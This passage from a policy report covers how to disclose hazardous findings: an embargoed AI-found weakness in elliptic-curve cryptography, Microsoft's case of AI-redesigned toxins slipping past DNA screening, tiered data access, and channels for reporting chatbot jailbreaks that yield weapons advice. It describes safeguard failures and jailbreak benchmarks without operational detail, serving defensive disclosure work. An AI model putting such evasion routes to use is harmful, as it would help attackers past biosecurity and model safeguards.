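On the same day as the NSA's urgent advice, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to move quickly. Although anyone could read both announcements, Valsorda thought the calmer one was for the general public and the urgent one for specialists.

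As investors reacted to the confusion, Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*), and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the December 5 announcements by the companies and the government as an attempt to avoid repeating that chaos. By then, speculation had moved from vague claims to particular attacks (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*).

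The December 5 statement contained several facts that would have been safe to publish three days earlier: the post-quantum standards were unaffected, the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers Anthropic had just released, and two companies were moving their own systems within months. None of this helps an attacker much. Finders and governments planning a partial disclosure should prepare such a statement in advance and release it with the first warning, since a rumor can force them to publish early.

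### Did two companies find it independently?

According to the joint statement, the companies found the weaknesses "separately", which matters for how long secrecy can last. If OpenAI found them without knowing of Anthropic's work, a third laboratory could too, possibly in a country that would keep them secret and use them. Tangermann, relaying the *Times*, gives a somewhat different account, in which Anthropic had known of the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October and OpenAI managed to "replicate" it in November.

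A team that replicates a result may already know that it is possible and roughly where to look. Replication is then much easier than discovering the result from nothing, as Bostrom's concept of an idea hazard would predict. The two accounts are compatible if the *Times*'s sources used the word loosely, but they support very different estimates of the risk.

Even if OpenAI's discovery was independent, a single event would be too little to estimate the rediscovery rate with any precision. If it came 30 days after Anthropic's, the constant-rate model would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent for the chance of rediscovery within 60 days. The two laboratories also have similar models and were both looking for such weaknesses, so their experience may not apply to anyone else.

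Anthropic and OpenAI endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Chen's reported instruction to avoid the subject is partly at odds with that argument. It might prevent an accidental leak from OpenAI, but it would not affect a foreign laboratory and could leave defenders with less warning of the next weakness.

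### What should end an embargo

A fix is the most obvious reason to end an embargo, but people have to agree on what counts as a fix. The developer of a hosted model can block the reported prompts and test variations, but some old cryptographic systems will never change. A coordinator could choose a practical threshold in advance, such as when major browsers stop trusting the affected algorithm. int08h reports March 15, 2027 as the date when Chrome plans to stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that vouch for websites.

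Deadlines matter most when the party responsible does nothing. In July 2026 Mindgard published an unfixed software flaw in the coding tool Cursor, presenting full disclosure in its post *Cursor 0day* as the only protection left. Publishing made sense as a last resort because Cursor's users could take precautions once they knew. A reliable deadline also gives frustrated finders a reason to wait. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that finders may publish in anger when a vendor threatens them or breaks its promises, citing a researcher's recent release of six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

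If there is no fix to wait for, the disclosure deadline should trigger a review. Every 60 or 90 days, whoever wants to keep the finding secret would have to give someone outside the company current reasons, such as what defenders have done since the last review and what they still need. Without a deadline, the finding stays secret because nobody has to decide whether to disclose it.

When there are signs that attackers are exploiting a flaw in ordinary software, the disclosure schedule shortens to about a week, because users who know about the flaw can disable the product or watch for attacks. Publishing a jailbreak doesn't give potential victims the same protection. A hospital, for example, cannot defend itself by learning the prompt that an attacker used on a chatbot. The prompt should therefore stay private, but the finder or coordinator should immediately warn every affected developer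 and the authorities, and the developer should restrict the model if necessary.

Waiting for signs of exploitation would be especially risky with the cryptographic weakness. Someone who records encrypted traffic and decrypts it on their own computer leaves no trace on the victim's network. Developers of open-weight models have the same difficulty because they cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy. In both cases, a lack of reported attacks is poor evidence that none have happened.

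Independent rediscovery should also shorten an embargo, since a second honest finder makes it more likely that a dishonest person has found the same problem. But somebody has to notice that the two reports match. Two testers bound by separate confidentiality agreements cannot compare their findings, and two companies may not want to. A coordinator that sees both reports could bring the deadline forward without telling either finder who the other is.

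If only the subject of a finding leaks, officials should confirm the subject. Once several well-informed people had named elliptic curves, official silence about the algorithm did little to hinder attackers and left cautious operators without confirmation. Officials could have named the algorithm and still withheld how the attack works, what an attacker needs and how much computing it takes.

Anthropic and OpenAI set no date or condition for publishing their methods. They have a good reason to keep the methods secret for a long time, because publication would help anyone holding old recordings to read them, even after every live system had changed. But other cryptographers need to know whether the same mathematics threatens algorithms still considered safe. The companies could let a few outside specialists, such as members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, study the methods in confidence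 and review the case for secrecy at fixed intervals.

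## How to report weapons-relevant evidence without spreading it

A developer trying to fix a model that gives out weapons advice may need the same prompts and answers that could help an attacker. Redacting the most dangerous details makes a report safer to send, but the developer may be unable to tell a serious finding from a mistaken one without them.

Biologists and DNA companies faced this problem between 2023 and 2025, after researchers at Microsoft found that AI-redesigned toxins could get past the checks on DNA orders. Outsiders can follow the case from the first private notice to publication, which is rare for a hazardous finding.

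### The protein design case

To make a new protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA that encodes it. Sellers such as Twist Bioscience check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its effect, stays the same. The seller's comparison may then miss it.

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his staff, redesigned the toxin ricin on a computer while preparing a case study for a workshop. The project's summary page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates their first report to October 27, 2023. Horvitz, Wittmann and two of their partners later said in a Microsoft Research podcast that Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, two large sellers of synthetic DNA, agreed to run thousands of the redesigned sequences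 through their screening software, which missed them.

Microsoft privately showed the report to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a software term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The researchers then formed a response team, modeled on software emergency response teams, that included people who understood the threat and people who ran the defenses.

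| Date | What happened | Who was told |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First report on ricin | A few trusted contacts |
| Within one or two weeks of the discovery | First patch | The main makers and users of screening software |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Tests on more proteins, and broader patches | The response team and its partners |
| About July 2024 | Notice of the flaw, with the fix | DNA companies worldwide, through their industry group |
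| December 2024 | Preprint with many details withheld | The public |
| October 2, 2025 | Full paper in *Science* | The public, with the most sensitive data for approved applicants only |

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the confidential repair work took 10 months. Wittmann's figure of one or two weeks covers only the first patch, which dealt with ricin. The team then had to find out whether the repairs worked for other proteins, so it chose 62 toxins, most of them subject to export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins to test.

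### Screening before and after the patches

Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team produced about 76,000 designs based on those 72 proteins. The original software flagged nearly all of the natural proteins but missed many of the altered versions. Results varied by tool, and Wittmann says that in some cases the software flagged barely any of the designs most likely to work.

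The team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2024), reports that after the patches, the tools caught an average of 97 percent of the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to keep their original function. Science News reports the remainder as about 3 percent of variants, but that rate applies only to this subset, so it doesn't mean that about 2,300 of all 76,000 variants were missed. The 97 percent is also an average across several tools, so a customer of the weakest one had less protection.

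Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins to test in the laboratory whether redesigned proteins still work. They concluded that the common design tools of early 2024 could not yet reliably change a protein enough to evade screening while preserving its function. The gap in screening was therefore real, but probably less dangerous than the count of missed sequences suggests. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

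The repair may not last. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched tools a harder test and found them effective against the design tools now in wide use. But this kind of screening will fail if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Diggans wants someone to repeat the exercise every six months. David Relman, a Stanford researcher not involved in the project, praised it but sees a much larger problem coming, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

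### Tiered access to the withheld data

Wittmann says the team spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some of the experts it consulted wanted everything made public so that people could build better defenses, while others wanted nothing released. When the team submitted its paper to *Science* with some details missing, the reviewers asked for them.

The authors gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, says the authors asked whether each item would make an attacker's work easier than public tools already did. They sorted what remained into three tiers: the redesigned sequences alone, the sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the code that produced the sequences.

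Applicants for access must give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply. The arrangement also includes rules for declassifying data once the risk falls and for passing it to another organization if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

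Asking about added risk led the authors to publish some information as well as withhold some. Alexanian points out that the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the 2024 preprint left out. She also says the preprint's data made it more convincing to scientists who had read many warnings about AI and biology. Keeping the finding entirely secret would have persuaded nobody outside the group.

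Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally accepted tiered access for an information hazard. The 2026 follow-up uses the same system for its supplementary data. Others have similar plans for tools and data that could help with biological weapons. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter, 2026) proposes such a plan for AI design tools. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, intends to require stricter identity checks for the riskier parts of its planned research platform.

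### Conditions that may not recur

The biggest advantage was that a harmful design had to pass through a DNA company before it could hurt anyone. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes complex gene production as concentrated in a few providers and countries. The finders could therefore reach most of the people who had to act, who could then fix the problem with a software update. There may be no such checkpoint when a model gives good advice about a weapon made from ordinary chemicals.

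The companies also already had an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in 10 countries and a board chaired by Diggans. They compete for customers but have shared screening practices since 2010. Microsoft wasn't trying to win business from them by exposing a flaw in their products, and they had little reason to deny it. Someone who reports a jailbreak, by contrast, is often telling a company that its own safeguards failed.

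Even here, the channel did not reach every provider, because membership in the consortium is voluntary and companies that don't screen orders have no screening system to patch. IFP estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial providers need to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

The finders' position also helped. Horvitz had worked with the White House science office, and a question from Microsoft reached the chief executive of Twist. A graduate student with the same result might have sent it to a general inbox. Few academics could pay for permanent custody of their data. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that independent researchers and small startups lack the resources to run managed access and need government funding.

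Finally, the gap stayed secret long enough. The design tools were free to download, so others could have found it during those months. No public evidence suggests that anyone used it, but the team could not have known at the start that it had so much time.

### Parts of a restricted channel

The protein case and earlier proposals suggest six parts for a channel for reporting weapons-relevant findings about AI models. Most of these parts exist somewhere, but no channel open to finders in general combines them.

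| Part | What exists | What is missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| First notice without harmful content | Some finders send redacted reports | A standard notice that every developer accepts |
| Identity checks | IBBIS checks applicants for data; OpenAI and Anthropic vet bounty testers | One check that several developers recognize |
| Encrypted transfer | The technology is widely available | A shared secure inbox with trained staff |
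| Specialist reviewers | IBBIS has an expert committee | Reviewers who assess AI findings for all affected developers |
| Limits on copies | IBBIS uses tiers and signed agreements | A rule for deleting prompts and answers after the fix |
| Separate public summary | Researchers publish results without operational details | A right to publish one under bounty agreements |

The jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would provide several of the things that are missing. The government clearinghouses described earlier would provide others, but none of them accepts such findings from the public yet.

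Suppose a chemist discovers that a company's chatbot will help with a chemical weapon. The first notice to the company would give the model and version, the date, the general type of weapon, how many attempts succeeded and whether the chemist thinks other models are affected. It would also say that the chemist has the evidence and hasn't shown it to anyone. It would leave out the prompts and the chatbot's answers, so it could go to an ordinary inbox, where a junior employee could open it without learning anything useful for making a weapon.

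The channel would then give the chemist a case number and check their identity. The identity check protects the reviewers from fraud and helps them judge whether the chemist is qualified to call an answer dangerous. It should not be required for the first notice, because an anonymous finder may also be right. If the finder stays anonymous, the reviewers could try to reproduce the problem themselves from the general description.

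Often the chemist would not need to send the dangerous text. The company that hosts a chatbot usually has a record of the conversation, so the chemist could send its identification number, as Microsoft already asks Copilot testers to do, and authorized staff could look it up. If the company keeps no record, the chemist could send only the prompts over an encrypted connection, and the company could generate the answers on its own secure computers. With an open-weight model, the reviewers could run the prompts on the same version with the same settings. The answers would then exist in fewer places, though the prompts would still need protection.

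The chemist could also test the safeguard with harmless questions, much as Ikonomova and colleagues used safe proteins in place of toxins. If a filter is supposed to block a whole subject, getting an answer that is already in standard textbooks can show that it failed. This evidence is weaker, because the filter may block harmless questions only as a safety margin and could still stop dangerous ones. A specialist would still have to try one or two serious questions in a controlled setting.

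After review, the channel would keep one encrypted master copy and record everyone who opened it. Affected companies would get the prompts they need, and DNA sellers or health agencies would get a description of what to watch for. The finder and the reviewers would agree on a separately written public summary, so that nobody has to make one by redacting the full report and risk missing something.

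### What researchers publish and withhold

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to write such a summary for a finding with no patch in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They used eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity to compare biology novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. They recruited 57 people, 47 of whom had technical backgrounds and did the coding tasks. Participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

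Adjusted accuracy was about 5 percent for novices without AI and just over 17 percent for novices with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. About 90 percent of those with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The work took place entirely on computers, and an earlier trial of laboratory work found no significant overall benefit, so the result doesn't show that the novices could have made anything.

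In their impact statement, the researchers acknowledge that publishing the study creates an attention hazard, because it shows people held back by a lack of expertise that AI can supply some of it. They justify publication under a principle called "informed openness", arguing that hiding the result would leave governments and developers unprepared. The paper reports combined scores and names the models, but omits operational details that could help someone misuse the models.

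MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, withholds more. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, it treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. It considered how severe and widespread that harm would be, whether the content has lawful uses, and whether attackers are held back more by a lack of information or of materials.

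| Material | MLCommons's decision |
|---|---|
| Overall grade for each system | Published |
| Results for each type of hazard, pooled across systems | Published |
| Results for each system on each type of hazard | Withheld for now |
| The specific attacks, finished prompts and code | Withheld, with access for authorized auditors |
| Scoring rules and the graders' measured error rates | Published |

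For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. It reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation, although that content has no lawful purpose, because child-safety experts said that results for individual systems would help the organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results later, with margins of error.

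The current secrecy is partly due to concerns about accuracy. The benchmark used only 24 basic prompts for each hazard. If a system failed on half of 24 independent prompts, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 20 percentage points either way. Publishing such an imprecise figure for one system could send attackers to the wrong model and needlessly damage a developer's reputation.

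### When a summary points to a route

Some people reasonably worry that any public result, however general, creates an attention hazard. For example, in MLCommons's pooled results, weapons were among the hazards for which jailbreaks most increased the rate of unsafe answers. All eight systems it tested are open-weight, so someone could download and try them all.

Pooled results can also reveal how an individual system performed. Suppose eight systems in a benchmark gave unsafe answers about weapons 20 percent of the time on average. The next edition adds one system, and the average rises to 24 percent. If the other results and the number of tests per system haven't changed, the new system's rate is 9 × 24 − 8 × 20, or 56 percent. Before each release, a publisher should check whether readers could work out a single system's rate this way, and could prevent it by adding or replacing several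 systems at once.

The risk from a summary depends mostly on how much it narrows an attacker's search. A summary that names one unprotected model and one weapon narrows the search a great deal, even if it includes no prompts. Saying that AI helps novices with biology does little to narrow it, and many people already believed that. Zhang and colleagues' result is fairly safe to summarize, though their finding about weak safeguards may encourage someone who would otherwise have given up.

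Waiting for a fix before publishing can reduce the danger further. The protein researchers publicly named ricin and explained the type of gap only after the companies had the fix. If defenders can't fix the problem, the author can still describe the defense that needs work instead of the attack that defeats it. A seller can act on the recommendation "DNA sellers should update their screening software," and an attacker learns much less from it than from an account of which orders got through.

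### Legal limits on holding and sending evidence

A finder can break the law by sending hazardous material even to the right people, and the rules differ by subject. For biology, Judd (2026) notes in a memo on federal biological data that the main US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins regulates physical possession but not access to genetic sequences. A researcher may therefore need government approval to store a virus but not its genetic sequence.

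Export controls can still apply. US rules cover technical information about making some controlled items, including certain pathogens and chemicals. Sending this information abroad may require a license, and so may showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department's rules generally don't treat sending unclassified information as an export if it is properly encrypted and meets conditions on where it is stored, but letting a foreign recipient decrypt it can count as an export.

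Export-control rules are poorly suited to restricted reporting. The Commerce Department's regulations generally exempt unclassified information that is freely available to the public and manuscripts that authors send to reviewers and intend to publish. Material that the author intends to keep secret doesn't clearly qualify for either exemption. A careful finder who sends evidence to three foreign specialists could therefore face more legal uncertainty than one who posts it online. Governments could correct this with a narrow exemption for reports to approved reviewers.

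Nuclear weapons have the strictest rules. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if no government employee produced it. In 1979 the government used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided how far the law can bind private citizens. A finder whose chatbot produces what looks like a bomb design should not email it to anyone, including the developer, whose staff may not be allowed to hold it either. Notifying the developer and the Energy Department, which oversees this kind of secrecy, without including the chatbot's output would be safer.

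The US ban on distributing instructions for weapons of mass destruction applies to people who intend the instructions to be used for a violent crime or know that the recipient does, which should protect an honest report. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 goes further and makes it an offense to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Having a reasonable excuse is a defense, and safety research may well qualify, but a finder would have to rely on that defense after the fact.

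FLARE-AI's screening question already diverts child sexual abuse material to the authorities, which is a precedent for sending weapons-relevant evidence elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, though Google has a separate legal reporting process for illegal content.

The form could ask a similar question about weapons and, if the finder says yes, replace the boxes for prompts, answers and attachments with the notice without content. It should still let the finder submit a report, because the developer needs to know that a safeguard failed, and many finders won't know whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous or just sounds that way. The form also needs somewhere to send these finders. In the United States, child-abuse reports go to an established national center, but there is no equivalent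 for a member of the public with weapons-relevant AI output.

Lawmakers can also authorize the testing itself. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let approved testers legally check whether AI models can produce child abuse images. Extending that idea to weapons would give specialists clear permission to hold evidence, provided they follow security rules and accept inspections.

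### Checking claims that few people can see

When the evidence for an alarming claim is withheld, as Transluce's information hazard exception allows, readers have to trust the people who withheld it. A company could exaggerate a danger to make its model look powerful or to argue for rules that hurt its competitors.

Controlled review lets selected people check evidence that is withheld from the public. MLCommons keeps its prompts, answers and scoring records for authorized auditors, and one member organization has reviewed its attacks. Scientists can apply to IBBIS for the protein data and try to reproduce the results. After checking a claim, reviewers can publish whether they agree with it without repeating the dangerous parts.

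New technology may let people check each other's work without exchanging secrets. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a test in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and the model were loaded into the enclave. Google didn't see the questions, the institute didn't see the model's parameters, and only the institute could read and grade the answers in its run. The questions came from a general safety test, but the same method could check a weapons finding while keeping the prompts from everyone except the reviewers, who would still have to read the answers.

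Reviewers may also disagree. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' opinions of the protein paper varied widely and largely reflected their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the argument by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see if they worked as weapons. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein design models, said his reviewers agreed fairly easily after the company asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks.

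A disclosure channel could require anyone who wants a passage removed to explain what it would let an attacker do that public sources do not. The panel would then vote, and the published summary would include the result. Readers could see from a split vote that the danger is uncertain, which they couldn't learn if the disputed parts were silently removed.

Experts with security clearances can also compare a finding with intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to build, and the law may require their involvement for nuclear material. Another speaker at the workshop, Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, suggested that government facilities could carry out risky experiments under strict controls. Such experiments could settle some questions that computer predictions can't, but making a dangerous protein to test a warning creates a new hazard, so researchers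 should use harmless stand-ins first.

Clearances also have drawbacks. They shut out most foreign scientists and may prevent a cleared reviewer from telling the finder why the government disagrees. The agency that grants the clearance may also want a particular answer. For most chemical and biological findings, a vetted panel of university, industry and government specialists would be easier to assemble and more credible to people in other countries. Cleared experts could join when a question depends on classified information, provided the government publishes their overall conclusion, how confident they are and whether any of them dissented.
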